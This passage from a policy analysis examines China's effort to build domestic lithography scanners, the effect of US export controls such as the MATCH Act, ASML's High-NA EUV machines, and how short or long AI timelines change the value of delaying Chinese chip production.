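The memory maker YMTC is the best example. It got about half its equipment from American suppliers before the United States restricted sales to it in 2022, and it is now moving towards factories with mostly Chinese machines. Attitudes to domestic lithography machines have also changed. A Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had "ever dared" to run one in its factory, but within three years SMIC was buying them. Goldman Sachs expects spending on chipmaking equipment in China to rise from about $44 billion in 2026 to $61 billion in 2028, so a supplier that wins customers now could grow quickly.

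The MATCH Act would strengthen this effect. Its Senate text names SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, the three reported buyers of Aishengna's first scanners, among the companies that deserve comprehensive controls. At present they can put most of their production on whichever machine is better, the Chinese one or ASML's. If they could no longer buy or maintain ASML's machines, they would have to make the Chinese ones work.

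However, China began trying to build its own scanner long before the export controls, so the effort is not entirely a response to them. YMTC's experience also comes mainly from etching and coating machines, which Chinese companies were already making close to the standard that advanced factories need. ChinaTalk treats lithography as the exception, and says advanced chipmaking in China might be crippled for some years if ASML's machines stopped working.

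Export controls give domestic toolmakers a committed buyer, but they also harm that buyer. A chipmaker with fewer good scanners can spare less production time to test bad ones, and has a worse standard to judge them by. If it has no alternative, its supplier may feel little pressure to improve, as happened with Soviet computers.

On balance, the controls have probably made Chinese chipmakers more willing to test domestic scanners and brought reliable ones somewhat closer. But they have probably reduced China's computing power so far, because the loss of foreign machines is immediate and domestic replacements take years to mature. The benefit to Chinese suppliers grows with time, so stricter controls look better to a government that cares mainly about the next five years than to one that cares about the next twenty.

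### ASML's next machines and the effect of AI

ASML has moved on to High-NA EUV scanners, whose higher numerical aperture (0.55 instead of 0.33) lets them print lines about 40% narrower. Intel already uses them for a product made in high volume, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, and TSMC plans to do so from 2030. The new machines expose only half the usual field at once, which is awkward for very large AI chips, so ASML and TSMC have started an initiative to move the industry to larger masks.

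A Chinese EUV machine that arrives in the late 2030s may therefore be two generations behind. The lag would make each Chinese chip less efficient than a foreign rival's, but it would not reduce the number of chips China could make. The gap matters most if AI companies compete on total computing power, and less if a country needs only enough chips for particular military or scientific uses.

AI could also speed up the engineering itself. The AI Futures Project points out that an EUV machine needs millions of lines of code, which AI can already help write, and that better simulations could replace some experiments. More capable systems might run laboratories or find patterns in factory data. But engineers still have to build parts, expose wafers and wait for rare faults to appear.

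Suppose a ten-year programme consists of four years of design and software work and six years of physical testing. If AI makes the first part three times as fast, the programme still takes more than seven years. That total would change a great deal if AI also reduced the testing needed, but whether it will is harder to predict. ASML and its suppliers can use the same tools, perhaps in better versions, so AI could help China build its first reliable machine sooner without narrowing its gap with ASML.

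### Short and long AI timelines

The same organisation's later forecast for AI itself makes the lithography dates look very distant. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

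If they are right, it hardly matters whether China gets enough immersion scanners in 2032 or 2038. Even a perfect scanner delivered in late 2027 would need months of installation and adjustment before it helped produce any finished chips. China's computing power at the decisive time would depend on the chips it already had, those it could import, smuggle or rent abroad, and those SMIC could make with ASML's machines. Past export controls would matter because they had already limited that supply. A new servicing ban might come too late, unless the machines failed as quickly as its most optimistic supporters expect.

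Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the finished model. Even with the model, China would still need chips to run it, and the number of chips would limit how many copies could work at once.

Suppose instead that such AI arrives in 2034, and that controls delay large-scale Chinese chip production from 2031 to 2036. The delay would then be extremely important, because China would lack chips at the decisive time instead of having had them for three years. If the AI arrived in 2045, China would have had its own machines for at least nine years with or without the controls. It might even be better off with the controls, if they led it to build a complete industry that no foreign government could cut off. A five-year delay therefore matters most on intermediate timelines, when AI arrives between the two dates.

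The November forecast also makes the June one less certain. ASML's history shows how fast human engineers develop lithography machines, so it would be a much poorer guide to the 2030s if AI surpassed those engineers in 2028. Progress might then depend on how much computing power each country could devote to AI engineers, which would favour the countries already ahead.

Lifland and colleagues want companies and governments to slow AI development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A pause of several years would make the lithography dates important again. China could keep improving its scanners during it, so the countries negotiating an agreement would have to decide whether it should also cover chipmaking machines.
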